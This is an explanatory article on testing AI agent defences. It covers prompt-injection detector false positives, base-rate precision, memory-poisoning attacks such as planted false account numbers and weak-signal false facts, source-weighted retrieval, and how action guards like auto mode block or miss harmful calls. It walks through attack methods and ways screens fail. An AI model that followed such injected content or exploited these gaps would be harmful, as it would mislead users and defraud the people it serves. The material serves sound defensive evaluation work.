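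Shire and Kim tested seven detectors, three of which they trained themselves. The best of the three, a fine-tuned version of the language model DeBERTa, flagged only 1.2% of benign prompts in held-out data from the same sources as its training data. But it flagged 31.4% of the security-related prompts from public collections and 48.1% of the ones written for the test. These figures are averages over five training runs. A plain list of suspicious phrases flagged no benign prompts and hardly any attacks in the held-out data, but it also flagged 22.9% of the security-related prompts.

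Even among the public prompts, the share flagged varied widely by source. The DeBERTa detector flagged 37.0% of those from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, 18.3% of those from OpenAssistant and 4.7% of those from Dolly, although the same topic filter had selected all three groups. It flagged 59.1% of the public prompts that contained phrases such as "act as a" or "imagine you are", and 24.7% of the others. When Shire and Kim wrapped a sample of the harmless prompts in JSON, a data format that many tools return, the detector flagged 71.9% of them.

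Raising the detector's threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 would remove few of these false positives. Shire and Kim found that, in one training run, 62.8% of the harmless security-related prompts scored 0.1 or less, 32.1% scored 0.9 or more, and only about 5% fell in between. The higher threshold would therefore clear at most 5% of the prompts and leave a false-positive rate of about 32%. A threshold high enough to clear the rest would also make the detector miss real attacks.

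Shire and Kim then searched all thresholds for one that flagged no more than 10% of the public prompts and kept an F1 score of at least 0.95 on the held-out data. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and precision (the share of flagged items that are malicious). None of their three detectors had such a threshold in any training run. With an acceptable F1 score, the DeBERTa detector's lowest false-positive rate was 22.6% on average. Recalibrating the scores could not help, because it rescales them without changing the order of the items.

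Shire and Kim selected their detectors' thresholds in steps of 0.002. If they used the same steps in this search, they tried no values between 0.998 and 1, so a finer search might find a somewhat better compromise.

Retraining the DeBERTa detector greatly reduced its false positives, but only on text that resembled the new training examples. Shire and Kim added 419 harmless examples in the style of prompts they had written. The false-positive rate on those prompts fell from 48.1% to 0.1%, but on the public prompts it fell only from 31.4% to 31.0%. A developer who tested only on Shire and Kim's prompts would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

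PIDS-Bench consists of English user prompts, not tool outputs, and its harmless prompts are deliberately difficult. Shire and Kim warn against using the results to predict performance on live traffic. A bookkeeping assistant probably handles few emails about system prompts, but an assistant for a security team might handle them all day.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. The share of all screened items that are malicious is called the base rate. If the base rate is b, the detection rate d and the false-positive rate f, then

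precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

Suppose a company's agents read 10,000 tool outputs a day, of which 10 are malicious. (These figures are invented, since the true base rate is rarely known.) A screen that detects 82.2% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, the best result on AgentDojo in Liu's tests, would raise about 8 true alarms a day and about 100 false ones from the 9,990 harmless outputs. Its precision would be about 8%, so more than nine in ten investigations would find nothing wrong. On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless items, the same screen would have a precision of almost 99%.

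Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.1% would leave about 10 false alarms a day and raise precision to about 45%. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the screen still detects 82.2% of attacks at the stricter threshold. Shire and Kim similarly calculated that their DeBERTa detector's precision was 89% when one item in ten was an attack, 43% at one in a hundred and 7% at one in a thousand.

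Testing for rates this low takes a lot of harmless data. Horizon-Labs, the detector behind the 82.2% figure, flagged none of AgentDojo's 339 clean outputs at its default threshold. Its true false positive rate could still be above zero, because a detector with a rate of 0.88% would have a 5% chance of flagging none of 339 independent outputs. In our example, a rate of 0.88% would mean 88 false alarms a day. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 harmless outputs with no false positives.

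### From flagged outputs to blocked tasks

Users notice failed tasks more than flagged outputs. The earlier calculation for web pages also applies to tasks. If a task has n outputs, each wrongly flagged with probability f, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − f)^n. AgentDojo's 97 tasks average about 3.5 outputs each, so we can compare this formula with the share of tasks that Liu found would be blocked.

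| Detector | Outputs flagged | Tasks blocked, predicted | Tasks blocked, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 71% | 69.1% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 71% | 59.8% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 74% | 53.6% |

The prediction is close for ProtectAI v2 and much too high for the other two. Of the three, Prompt Guard 1 flags the most outputs but blocks the fewest tasks.

One reason is that tasks differ in length. Suppose the screen flags 30% of outputs, and half the tasks have one output and half have six. The average is still 3.5 outputs, so the formula gives 71%. But the screen would block 30% of the short tasks and 88% of the long ones, which averages only 59%. Extra outputs add little to a long task's already high chance of being blocked, so they don't make up for the short tasks that get through.

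All three detectors screened the same tasks, so unequal task lengths can't explain why their results differ. The other reason is that errors cluster. If a detector flags one calendar record because of its format, it will probably flag the next one too, and if both belong to the same task, the second mistake blocks nothing new. Liu's percentages imply that ProtectAI v2 made 102 mistakes spread over 67 tasks, while Prompt Guard 1 made 108 in 52. When mistakes are rare, a detector can block more tasks than the formula predicts. An older ProtectAI detector blocked slightly more because the 12 outputs it flagged were in 12 different tasks.

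The formula also overestimates how many questions lose a memory to a defence. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) ran memory defences on ordinary conversations with no attacks. One defence used a language model to check the ten memories that the agent retrieved for each question, and it dropped 2.2% of them. The formula assumes that drops are independent, which gives about 20% of questions losing at least one memory. The measured figure was 14.9%, because affected questions lost about one and a half memories each on average. The formula gives a rough estimate, but counting blocked tasks directly is better and needs no extra data if the tester has recorded which output belongs to which task.

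### What happens after a flag

The harm from a false positive depends on what the system does next. Stopping the task is usually the most harmful response, since one mistake loses all the work. Liu's count of blocked tasks includes any that the agent would have failed anyway, so the loss in completed tasks can be smaller than the count. AgentDojo's developers measured that loss by running GPT-4o as the agent with no attack present. According to Bhowmik, a detector's false positives cut the share of tasks it completed from 69.0% to 41.5%.

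If the system drops only the flagged item, the agent may be able to carry on without it. In Bhowmik's experiment, dropping memories had no detectable effect on accuracy (+0.6 percentage points, 95% interval −2.6 to +3.8), even though a blind audit of 50 dropped memories found good grounds for dropping only two. The mistakes probably did little harm because the agent usually had nine other memories to work with, and the missing one often had no bearing on the question. (An earlier version of the study reported a loss of 4.4 points, but most of that came from running the defended and undefended agents on different models.) A mistake can do more harm when the agent has no substitute for the dropped item. If the system drops the only email containing an invoice, an agent that pays invoices won't pay that one, and may not tell anyone that it is missing.

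A person asked to review flagged content can overrule a false alarm, but people who see many harmless requests stop reading them carefully. The best evidence for this approval fatigue concerns requests to approve actions rather than flagged content. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers of the company's coding agent, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

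Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was comparing people with an automatic check that it was about to make the default. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose. And those who clicked through quickly may have been the ones who reached 50 prompts, in which case fatigue does not explain the whole decline. Still, other research supports it. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the action had been approved automatically, often because users had switched the prompts off to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do.

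The screen in the example above has a precision of 8%. Its reviewer sees about 108 alarms a day, of which 8 are real. A reviewer as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would stop about one attack a day and let the other seven through. It may be better to send what a noisy screen flags to a slower, more accurate check. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) points out that each false alarm then leads to only one more check. The company in our example would run that check on about 1% of its tool outputs.

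The mildest response to flagged content is to pass it on with a warning. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a screen that does this. When a tool output looks like an injection, the agent still receives it, along with a note to treat it as suspect and keep to what the user asked for. A false alarm therefore doesn't remove anything the agent needs, although it could make the agent distrust a genuine invoice. However, the agent also reads real attacks and may follow them despite the warning. Anthropic gives no false-positive rate for this screen and does not report how its warnings affect harmless tasks. A tester could measure that effect by attaching the same warning to harmless outputs at random and comparing how many tasks the agent completes with and without it.

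## Can a content screen detect a false statement that contains no instruction?

The attacker who poses as the merchant could bluntly tell the assistant to remember the new account number and use it in all future sessions. A subtler email would contain only "Our account number is now 4471 2093", which is also what the real merchant would write after changing banks. Dash and colleagues call poison strong-signal if its text contains a visible marker, such as a command to save something, and weak-signal if it reads like ordinary content. One of their strong-signal examples is a web page containing a command to remember that the user prefers to skip two-factor authentication. A weak-signal example is a guide to an office network that describes re-entering your password at a certain address, which belongs to the attacker, as standard procedure.

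Detection depends heavily on wording. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) devised 16 attacks on an office assistant and wrote each one twice, once as a directive and once as a false fact or a polite request. GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model they prompted to look for injections, detected 85% of the directives and 6% of the false facts and polite requests. DataFilter, a model trained to detect injections, detected none of the attacks in either form.

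### Six ways to poison a memory

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark with 3,240 attack cases and 2,997 benign ones. Each attack case has a task for the agent, poisoned outside content, the memory entry the attacker wants stored, and a later request meant to retrieve it. The attacks use all four routes into long-term memory described earlier: commands, standing rules, summaries and saved procedures.

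The benchmark's attack success rate measures only how often the agent stored the poison. A separate retrieval success rate measures how often stored poison later influenced the agent. An LLM judge decides both. The table gives the results for two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes.

| Attack | Signal | Stored, OpenClaw | Later influence, OpenClaw | Stored, Hermes | Later influence, Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
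| Command to save something | Strong | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Command that takes effect when the user says "yes" or "ok" | Strong | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Claim repeated until a summary includes it | Strong | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| False fact or policy | Weak | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| False record of a past success | Weak | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Harmful step in a saved procedure | Weak | not applicable | not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |

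To get the chance that an attack succeeds from start to finish, we have to multiply the two rates. A false fact ends up influencing OpenClaw in about 0.5% of cases (8.3% × 5.9%) and Hermes in about 27%. Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the difference comes from how they handle memory. Hermes saves more readily, and it loads what it has saved into its system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw, as Dash and colleagues describe it, retrieves a memory only when the model calls a search tool. (Ma and colleagues describe OpenClaw as reloading its memory files at each start, so its figures may depend on the version and settings.)

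Storage might be more common in real use, because the benchmark puts the poison from emails, chat messages and web pages in a block labelled as untrusted outside data. Real tool outputs usually lack this warning.

### What a pooled detection rate hides

Dash and colleagues then tested four prompt-injection defences on these attacks. PIGuard and CommandSans are small classifiers, DataFilter is an 8-billion-parameter model, and PromptArmor prompts a 70-billion-parameter model to find injections. The researchers also adapted three of the four defences to memory poisoning and tested them again.

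| Defence | False positives | Detection, all attacks | Detection, strong-signal | Detection, weak-signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.33% | 38.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% |
| PIGuard, adapted | 5.33% | 47.67% | 48.33% | 46.66% |
| CommandSans | 45.00% | 52.33% | 68.33% | 28.34% |
| CommandSans, adapted | 8.67% | 61.00% | 72.78% | 43.33% |
| PromptArmor | 1.00% | 67.67% | 84.44% | 42.50% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 2.67% | 61.60% | 74.45% | 42.34% |
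| DataFilter | 53.33% | 23.00% | 28.86% | 10.74% |

DataFilter flagged harmless text more than twice as often as it flagged attacks. PromptArmor had the best balance between detection and false positives. Its overall detection rate of 67.67% is an average of 84.44% for strong-signal attacks and 42.50% for weak-signal attacks, weighted by the number of each. That average implies a mix of 60% strong-signal and 40% weak-signal attacks, but the full benchmark has 1,800 strong-signal and 1,440 weak-signal cases, which would give 65.8%. A company whose attackers send only plausible falsehoods should expect a detection rate closer to 42.5% from the same detector at the same threshold.

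Pooling also hides the effects of adaptation. PIGuard's overall detection rate rose by 9 percentage points, but its detection of weak-signal attacks rose by 28 points while its detection of strong-signal attacks fell slightly. Its false-positive rate also rose from 0.33% to 5.33%. PromptArmor's overall detection rate fell by 6 points, with almost all of the loss on strong-signal attacks.

The weak-signal rate is itself an average over three quite different attack classes. Dash and colleagues do not report the classes separately, so we cannot tell how often PromptArmor detected a false fact as opposed to a false record of a past success. Torres and colleagues used the PromptArmor method with a different model and detected 6% of politely worded attacks. This suggests that the detection rate for some kinds of weak-signal poison is far below 42.5%.

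The false-positive rates are also less certain than their two decimal places suggest. Except for some of DataFilter's, the percentages closely match what a sample of 300 attacks and 300 harmless texts would give, rather than the whole benchmark. If that is the sample, PromptArmor's 1.00% means it flagged three harmless texts, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%. The rates depend on which harmless texts are tested. PIGuard flagged almost none here but 29.5% of the clean tool outputs from AgentDojo.

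### Three false memories for each question

*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested a plainer kind of poison that contained no commands, links or dangerous content. The test used Aegis, an open-source memory store for agents made by Karunanidhi's own company, Quantify Labs. Karunanidhi therefore had a reason to report good results, but most of the reported results are bad.

The experiment used LongMemEval, a benchmark of 500 questions about facts from long chat histories. Each question has its own history of about 50 sessions, and Aegis stores each exchange between user and assistant as one memory. To answer a question, Aegis retrieves the 15 highest-ranked memories, and a language model either answers from those alone or replies that they do not contain the answer. For 120 of the questions, Karunanidhi gave another model the question and the true answer, and had it invent a false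 answer and write three short exchanges asserting it. For instance, one user has 20 Spotify playlists, but in the false memory the user asks how many there are and the assistant replies that there are 15. The 360 false memories made up 1.2% of all stored memories.

Aegis screens each memory before storing it. The screen checks the format, looks for passwords and other secrets, applies rules for spotting injections, and can then ask a language model. The full screen detected 83.2% of InjecAgent's attacks and flagged 3.5% of the harmless sentences in NotInject. (The paper's abstract pairs the 83.2% with a false-positive rate of 1.5%, but the 1.5% was measured without the language model, when the screen detected 62%.) The same screen rejected none of the 360 false memories.

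The 83.2% overstates how well the screen recognises injections. The screen flagged 208 of 250 attacks, but the check for secrets caught 155 of those because they contained strings that looked like credentials. The language model caught the other 53, and the injection rules caught none. A sentence about playlists contains neither a credential nor a command, so neither check had anything to detect. The 83.2% is also not quite comparable with the zero, because it counts flags whereas the zero counts refusals, and the language model's verdict blocks a memory only if its confidence is at least 0.8. But Karunanidhi describes the poison as passing unflagged, so the difference probably doesn't matter here.

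With the false memories in place, accuracy fell from 0.850 to 0.300. Karunanidhi expresses this as utility retained, which is accuracy under attack divided by accuracy without one:

0.300 / 0.850 ≈ 35%

This measure includes harm that an attack success rate would miss. If false memories displace the true evidence and the model doesn't answer, the user gets no help even though the attacker's answer never appears. A false memory ranked first for every question, and false memories took three of the 15 retrieved places (20%), so practically every one of them reached the answering model.

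The figure of 1.2% understates the effort behind the attack. All 120 questions were targets, and each had three memories written for it, so the result doesn't mean that a few false statements ruin an agent's memory in general. Karunanidhi calls this the weakest attack of its kind, which is fair in terms of effort, because nobody refined the wording or tested it against the retrieval system. But the attacker did need to know the questions in advance. The merchant's impostor can predict the question, because an assistant that pays invoices will sooner or later look up the account number.

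### Ranking memories by source

Aegis has another defence, which works when the agent retrieves memories. It ranks them by a weighted sum:

score = ws × similarity + wt × trust + other terms

Similarity measures how close the memory's meaning is to that of the question. Trust depends only on the channel through which the memory arrived, and is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for untrusted channels such as web pages. If the other terms are equal, a trusted memory outranks an untrusted one only when

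(similarity of untrusted − similarity of trusted) < 0.7 × wt / ws

By default, Aegis sets wt = 0.15 and ws = 0.60, which gives a margin of 0.7 × 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.175. The false memories reused the wording of the questions, and their similarity was 0.32 higher than that of the true evidence. This gap exceeded the margin, so the false memories still ranked higher. The defence barely improved accuracy, from 0.300 to 0.317, a difference of two questions out of 120.

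Karunanidhi then changed the weights to wt = 0.35 and ws = 0.45, which widened the margin to 0.544. A false memory ranked first for 2% of the questions, and accuracy rose to 0.475, or 56% of its original value.

This test was too easy, because only the false memories carried the untrusted label. Karunanidhi built a version in which about a fifth of the harmless exchanges also counted as untrusted. In this version, the higher weight raised accuracy from 0.317 to 0.700. Some of the gain came from removing distractions, because none of the harmless exchanges pushed down the ranking held an answer.

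The last version contained no poison. Karunanidhi marked the true evidence as untrusted, as if the user had learned the facts from a web page or an outside email. Without source weighting, accuracy was 0.858. With the higher weight it was 0.0417, or five questions out of 120, and the system retrieved no true evidence for any of them. The model usually said that it could not answer, which is safer than confidently giving a wrong answer.

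An example with invented similarities illustrates why the evidence vanished. Suppose a true but untrusted memory has a similarity of 0.58. With a margin of 0.544, it ranks below every trusted memory with a similarity above 0.036, which in a long chat history could be nearly all of them. A false memory with a similarity of 0.90 ranks below only those above 0.356. This may explain why, at the higher weight, false memories still took 8.8% of the retrieved places in the original test, while true evidence from untrusted sources took none in the last one. The penalty was hardest on honest untrusted sources, who do not phrase their messages to match a future question.

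Karunanidhi concludes that no weight in this formula is usable, because any weight that stops the attacker also shuts out genuine outside content. Only two settings were tested, so the conclusion rests on the arithmetic and on the similarities in one system. The suggested alternative is a quota, which would limit how many retrieved places untrusted content can take and reserve some for it. Nobody has tested it on Aegis. A quota would keep trusted evidence among the retrieved memories, but if three places were reserved for untrusted content, the attacker's three memories could fill them all and a true email from outside would still be left out.

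### Can the text alone give a falsehood away?

Karunanidhi argues that better detectors would not have helped, because a screen would need the correct answer to recognise a false one. A statement about a private fact, such as a merchant's new account, can be true at one company and false at another, but a screen that reads only the text must give it the same score at both. More generally, if false statements look statistically just like true ones, the detection rate equals the false-positive rate at every threshold. A screen that stopped 90% of false account changes would then also refuse 90% of genuine ones.

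Attackers do not always meet that condition. PromptArmor detected 42.5% of MPBench's weak-signal attacks at a false-positive rate of about 1%, so it could distinguish many of them from the harmless texts, although Dash and colleagues describe them as indistinguishable from legitimate content. Some may have been detected because their claims are suspicious whether or not they are true. Dash and colleagues' examples include claims that users should skip authentication or type their password into an unfamiliar site. The adapted PIGuard may also have learned to recognise the style of the attacks, because a language model wrote them from templates and the harmless cases are separate texts instead of copies with the poison removed. Fomin found detectors relying on shortcuts of this kind.

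The false memories in Aegis were also statistically unusual in how well they matched the questions. A screen might learn to flag memories that read like the answer to a likely question. An attacker could respond with looser wording, but that would lower the memory's rank.

A model may also know from its training whether a public claim is true. *CommunityFact* (Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) tested this with claims about politics and finance from the fact-checking notes on X. It scored ten models by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for true and false claims, where random guessing gives about 50. With only the claim and its date, Grok-4.3 scored 53.9. It reached 71.6 when it reasoned before answering, the best result without web access, and 83.8 with a web search. A model can therefore detect some false public claims from the text and its general knowledge, and newer models may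 do better. General knowledge helps much less with a user's playlists or a supplier's bank details, which should not be in any training data.

A screen can also be useful without judging truth, by flagging claims that would do harm if they were false. Torres and colleagues built a defence of this kind. In its strictest version, a language model scores each proposed memory on seven points, including potential harm, source, and conflict with stored memories, and a bad score for harm is enough to reject it. Without a defence, the agents stored about 98% of the poisoned memories. The strictest version cut this to an average of 15% for the politely worded attacks on three stronger models, but with a small Llama model it still let in 77%. A version that asked only whether the memory would be useful let in at least 80% on the three stronger models.

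The low figure of 15% does not refute Karunanidhi's argument, since the strictest version of the defence also checks the source and existing memories. This version seems to impair the agents' work only modestly, as their answers in a simulated working week matched the reference answers slightly less well. But Torres and colleagues did not count how many harmless memories it refused, and their attackers did not know about the defence.

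### Evidence from outside the text

In the Aegis test, the memory store already held the correct number of playlists. Checking new statements against existing memories could have revealed the conflict between 20 and 15, but not which number was right. Genuine updates also conflict with old memories, so every real change of bank details would trigger such a check.

Corroborating sources might settle the conflict, but attackers can fabricate them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, compared rules for admitting claims to the shared memory of six-agent teams. They tested A-MemGuard, a published consistency check that compares a claim with its cited sources and similar memories. It rejected between 0% and 18% of false claims, depending on the model, because the false claims came with source text that supported them.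 Rules that required two independent sources rejected a false claim when the second source was an exact copy of the first, but admitted it 72% of the time when the copy was reworded.

Li and colleagues also gave such a rule a perfect record of which source had copied which, something no real system would have. The rule then refused the reworded copies, but when the second source was independent, it admitted 95% of false claims and 90% of true ones. Independent sources can both be wrong, or an attacker can control both.

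Records of where a claim came from help more. In the same experiments, a rule that admitted only claims backed by an authoritative type of source, with nothing contradicting them, rejected 84% to 88% of false claims, but also more than half of the true ones. The rule depended entirely on the source label. When a reworded false claim was labelled as coming from an official register, 70% of later answers repeated it, compared with none when it was labelled as ordinary web text. Attackers can also disguise a claim's origin in other ways, for instance by having the agent summarise their text in its own words. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, therefore assigns each memory a permanent record of its origin when it is first written, and passes that record on to anything derived from it.

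A memory's wording is a poor substitute for a record of its source. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, found that a system which estimated reliability from language gave a confidently phrased false memory a score of 0.96 out of 1. Capping the score according to the source kept attack success at 0%, even when the attacker flooded the memory, but this method requires source tracking, which Singh did not build. Showing the agent a memory's source is also not enough. In *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), agents acted on confidently worded memories whatever their source and ignored a label attached to them. A second, redundant source did help them tell true memories from false ones.

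Checking claims against evidence can also go wrong. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) found that systems were 14 to 22 percentage points more accurate with evidence chosen by people than with evidence the systems had retrieved. On one set of climate claims, language models were less accurate with retrieved evidence than with none. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) reports a similar problem for agents' memories. A wider search of the agent's history found support for nearly 60% of the memories whose own citations were insufficient, but more detailed checks also rejected valid memories. Tests of these checks should therefore include true claims that are hard to confirm.

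The best evidence for a private fact may be a phone call, but calling about every memory would be too slow. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes deciding whether to check a memory when the agent is about to act, based on how much harm a mistake would do. A stored address might be good enough for posting printed documents but need confirmation before the agent ships something valuable. In a simulation, this method spent 34% less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information, and neither allowed a harmful action. The study covered outdated memories, not attacks, and the method estimates the risk of error partly from a memory's age and source. It could therefore rate a recent false memory as safer than an old true one, so its estimates would need testing against poisoned memories. The idea still suits the bookkeeping assistant, which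 could store the merchant's new account as unconfirmed and ask someone to ring the number already on file before it sends any money there.

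## How is the rate of blocked high-risk actions measured?

To calculate the blocked high-risk action rate, a tester first has to decide which actions are high-risk and which of them the user authorised.

### Which actions are high-risk?

Most definitions of a high-risk action cover actions that move money, send data out of the organisation, change who has access to something, or can't be undone. Anthropic's auto mode, which replaces most approval prompts in its coding agent Claude Code with an automatic check, has more than twenty default rules for such actions. They cover destroying data or sending it out, weakening security (for example by switching off logs), running code from strangers, and skipping the reviews that protect shared systems. You can rarely tell from the name of the tool whether an action is high-risk. Uploading code to a team's private repository is routine, but uploading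 it to a public one can be a leak, so auto mode now checks whether the destination is public.

Auto mode sorts tool calls into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier, reading and searching, always go ahead. So do those in the middle tier, edits to files inside the project, because the user can review and reverse them. The highest tier covers shell commands, web requests and everything else, and these calls go to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block them. For the bookkeeping assistant, reading email would belong in the lowest tier and payments in the highest. A later payment may depend on a supplier's saved bank details, so saving them can be high-risk even though anyone can correct the note, as with a middle-tier edit. A tester who leaves such writes off the list of high-risk actions will miss the step that makes the merchant attack possible.

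It helps to grade an action's risk separately from whether the user authorised it. When Anthropic compared real Claude Code sessions, it graded harm from 0 (fully reversible) to 10 (irreversible and company-wide), and used another scale for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A harmful action that scored 7 or more and that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. A safety system had already flagged all of these sessions, and users had chosen their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect differences between the users of each mode.

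### The same payment, authorised and unauthorised

Suppose the assistant proposes to pay £1,200 to account 4471 2093. The tool, the amount and the account are the same in each of these cases:

| What the user asked for | Where the account number came from | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "Pay the April invoice to the merchant's new account, 4471 2093. I rang them to check." | The user | Authorised |
| "Sort this morning's email." | The attacker's email | Unauthorised, because the user asked for no payment |
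| "Pay the merchant's April invoice." | The attacker's email, by way of the assistant's notes | Unauthorised, because the user meant the merchant to get the money |

The payment in the last row is the hardest to label. The user asked for a payment of that amount, and only the account number is wrong. If the merchant had really changed banks, the same request and call would be authorised. The tester knows the right label from having planted the email, but the guard doesn't have that information.

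*Agent-Fence*, by Puppala, Hossain and colleagues, gives rules for separating these cases. In an unauthorised tool invocation, the agent uses a tool that is not on its list, goes over budget or uses a forbidden mode. An unsafe tool argument breaks a limit on how the agent may use an allowed tool, such as a spending cap. In a wrong-principal action, the agent treats the words of someone without authority as an order from someone who has it. The payment made while sorting email is a wrong-principal action. The payment of the April invoice counts as an unsafe argument only if the company keeps a list of approved accounts.

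Two reviewers independently labelled the ambiguous cases. On a sample of a fifth of the data, their Cohen's kappa was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Forbidden tools and unsafe arguments made up only 24% of the violations, and wrong-principal actions made up 27%, so a guard that checks calls against a fixed policy would miss many of the violations. The overall violation rate ranged from 29% to 51% across eight agent designs that used the same language model.

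These rates are less trustworthy than the definitions. Puppala and colleagues report that attacks through prompts succeeded less than 20% of the time under standard settings, but their table shows direct prompt injection succeeding in at least 30% of runs for all eight designs under the same settings.

A user can also authorise a command without authorising everything it does. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that users had requested verbatim and that auto mode allowed. One ran a deployment tool that overwrote the project's source code, and the other deleted three tables from a database while updating it. A tester who labels only the text of a command would count both of auto mode's decisions as correct. The paper's guard runs each command in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the system) and reads a short report of what changed, which was enough to block both. The guard took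 a median of 3.2 seconds per decision.

### A safer agent can have a lower block rate

The blocked high-risk action rate divides by the actions that the agent attempted, so it depends on the model as well as on the guard. Suppose a company runs the same 100 attacks before and after it switches to a better model, and keeps the same guard (the figures are invented):

| | Old model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
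| Attacks | 100 | 100 |
| Unauthorised actions attempted | 30 | 5 |
| Actions the guard stopped | 27 | 3 |
| Blocked high-risk action rate | 90% | 60% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 3 | 2 |

The block rate fell by 30 percentage points while the agent became slightly safer. If each attack leads to at most one attempted action, then

attack success rate = share of attacks that lead to an attempt × (1 − block rate)

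which gives 0.30 × 0.10 = 3% for the old model and 0.05 × 0.40 = 2% for the better one.

The guard may do worse with the better model because the attacks that still fool the model are subtle, which makes them harder for the guard to stop too. The drop could also be due to chance, since a guard that stops three actions out of five could have a true block rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

Anthropic reported a similar result in the system card (a developer's report on a model's safety tests) for Claude Fable 5.1. The security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker called Shade against several models in coding tasks, with and without a screen for injected instructions. This screen checks incoming content rather than actions, but the reduction is calculated the same way. The screen cut the attacker's success rate per attempt from 90.93% to 18.21% for Claude Opus 5, a reduction of 80%,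 and from 19.47% to 15.76% for Claude Sonnet 5 with extended reasoning, a reduction of only 19%. Sonnet 5 was still the safer of the two with the screen on, even though its reduction was much smaller.

A test shows little about how well a guard works if the model ignores almost every attack anyway. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate was only 0.09% with the permission checks switched off, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so the checks had almost nothing to block. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the company's coding agent Codex, are more informative. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automatic review, so the review prevented roughly 69% of the successes. OpenAI has since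 released a newer version of the review.

The simplest remedy is to publish the number of attacks, attempted actions and blocked actions along with the percentage. A tester can also give the guard a fixed set of dangerous calls, which keeps the denominator the same whichever model the agent uses, but this doesn't measure how often the agent would make such calls.

Retries can make the block rate misleading. When auto mode blocks a call, it gives Claude the reason and lets it look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, it asks a person to step in. If an attacker's instructions led the agent to try a payment three times and the guard blocked only the first two, the guard's block rate would be 67% even though the payment went through. The tester should therefore also count the attacks in which at least one unauthorised action got through.

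### AgentDojo and its three measures

Liu used AgentDojo's tool outputs to test detectors, but the benchmark was designed to test whole agents. It has 97 user tasks across four simulated environments, each with its own set of attacker goals. Pairing tasks with goals within each environment gives 629 security cases. In a banking case, the user might ask the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, while text planted in the file tells the agent to send money to the attacker. Ordinary code, not an LLM judge, then checks the environment to see whether the bill was paid and whether the attacker got any money.

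The benchmark measures utility without attack over the 97 tasks. It measures utility under attack and targeted attack success over the 629 security cases. Targeted attack success is the share of cases in which the attacker achieves the specific goal. None of these is a block rate, so a tester who wants one also has to log the calls the guard stopped.

By late 2026, off-the-shelf attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark rarely worked against well-trained agents, even small ones. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports on PIPETTE, a method from researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH that trains an agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. After this training, off-the-shelf attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. When not under attack, one of the trained models,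 Qwen3-4B, completed 64.95% of the tasks, compared with 61.86% before training, a difference of three tasks out of 97.

Attackers who kept rewriting their injections did better, succeeding on up to 10% of 40 tasks with around 250 tries each. The researchers had picked these tasks because simple attacks worked on them before training. PromptGuard, a detector that discards whatever it flags, blocked one attack slightly more often than PIPETTE but had lower utility under attack, as an agent using it completed only 16.19% of the users' tasks.

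A large set of attacks may have little variety. The same researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on 7,132 successful attacks from an automated tool and another copy on 4,282 from a different tool. At worst, new attacks hijacked the first copy in 19 of the 40 tasks and the second in 11. The researchers' explanation is that the tools kept rewording a few tricks. A block rate measured on thousands of such attacks could likewise reflect only how the guard handles a few tricks.

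### What action guards miss and wrongly block

The most detailed figures for a guard in wide use come from Anthropic's first report on auto mode. The guard is a classifier that works in two stages. First, a fast filter decides whether to block the call, with instructions to block if in doubt. If the filter would block the call, the model reviews it again and reasons before deciding.

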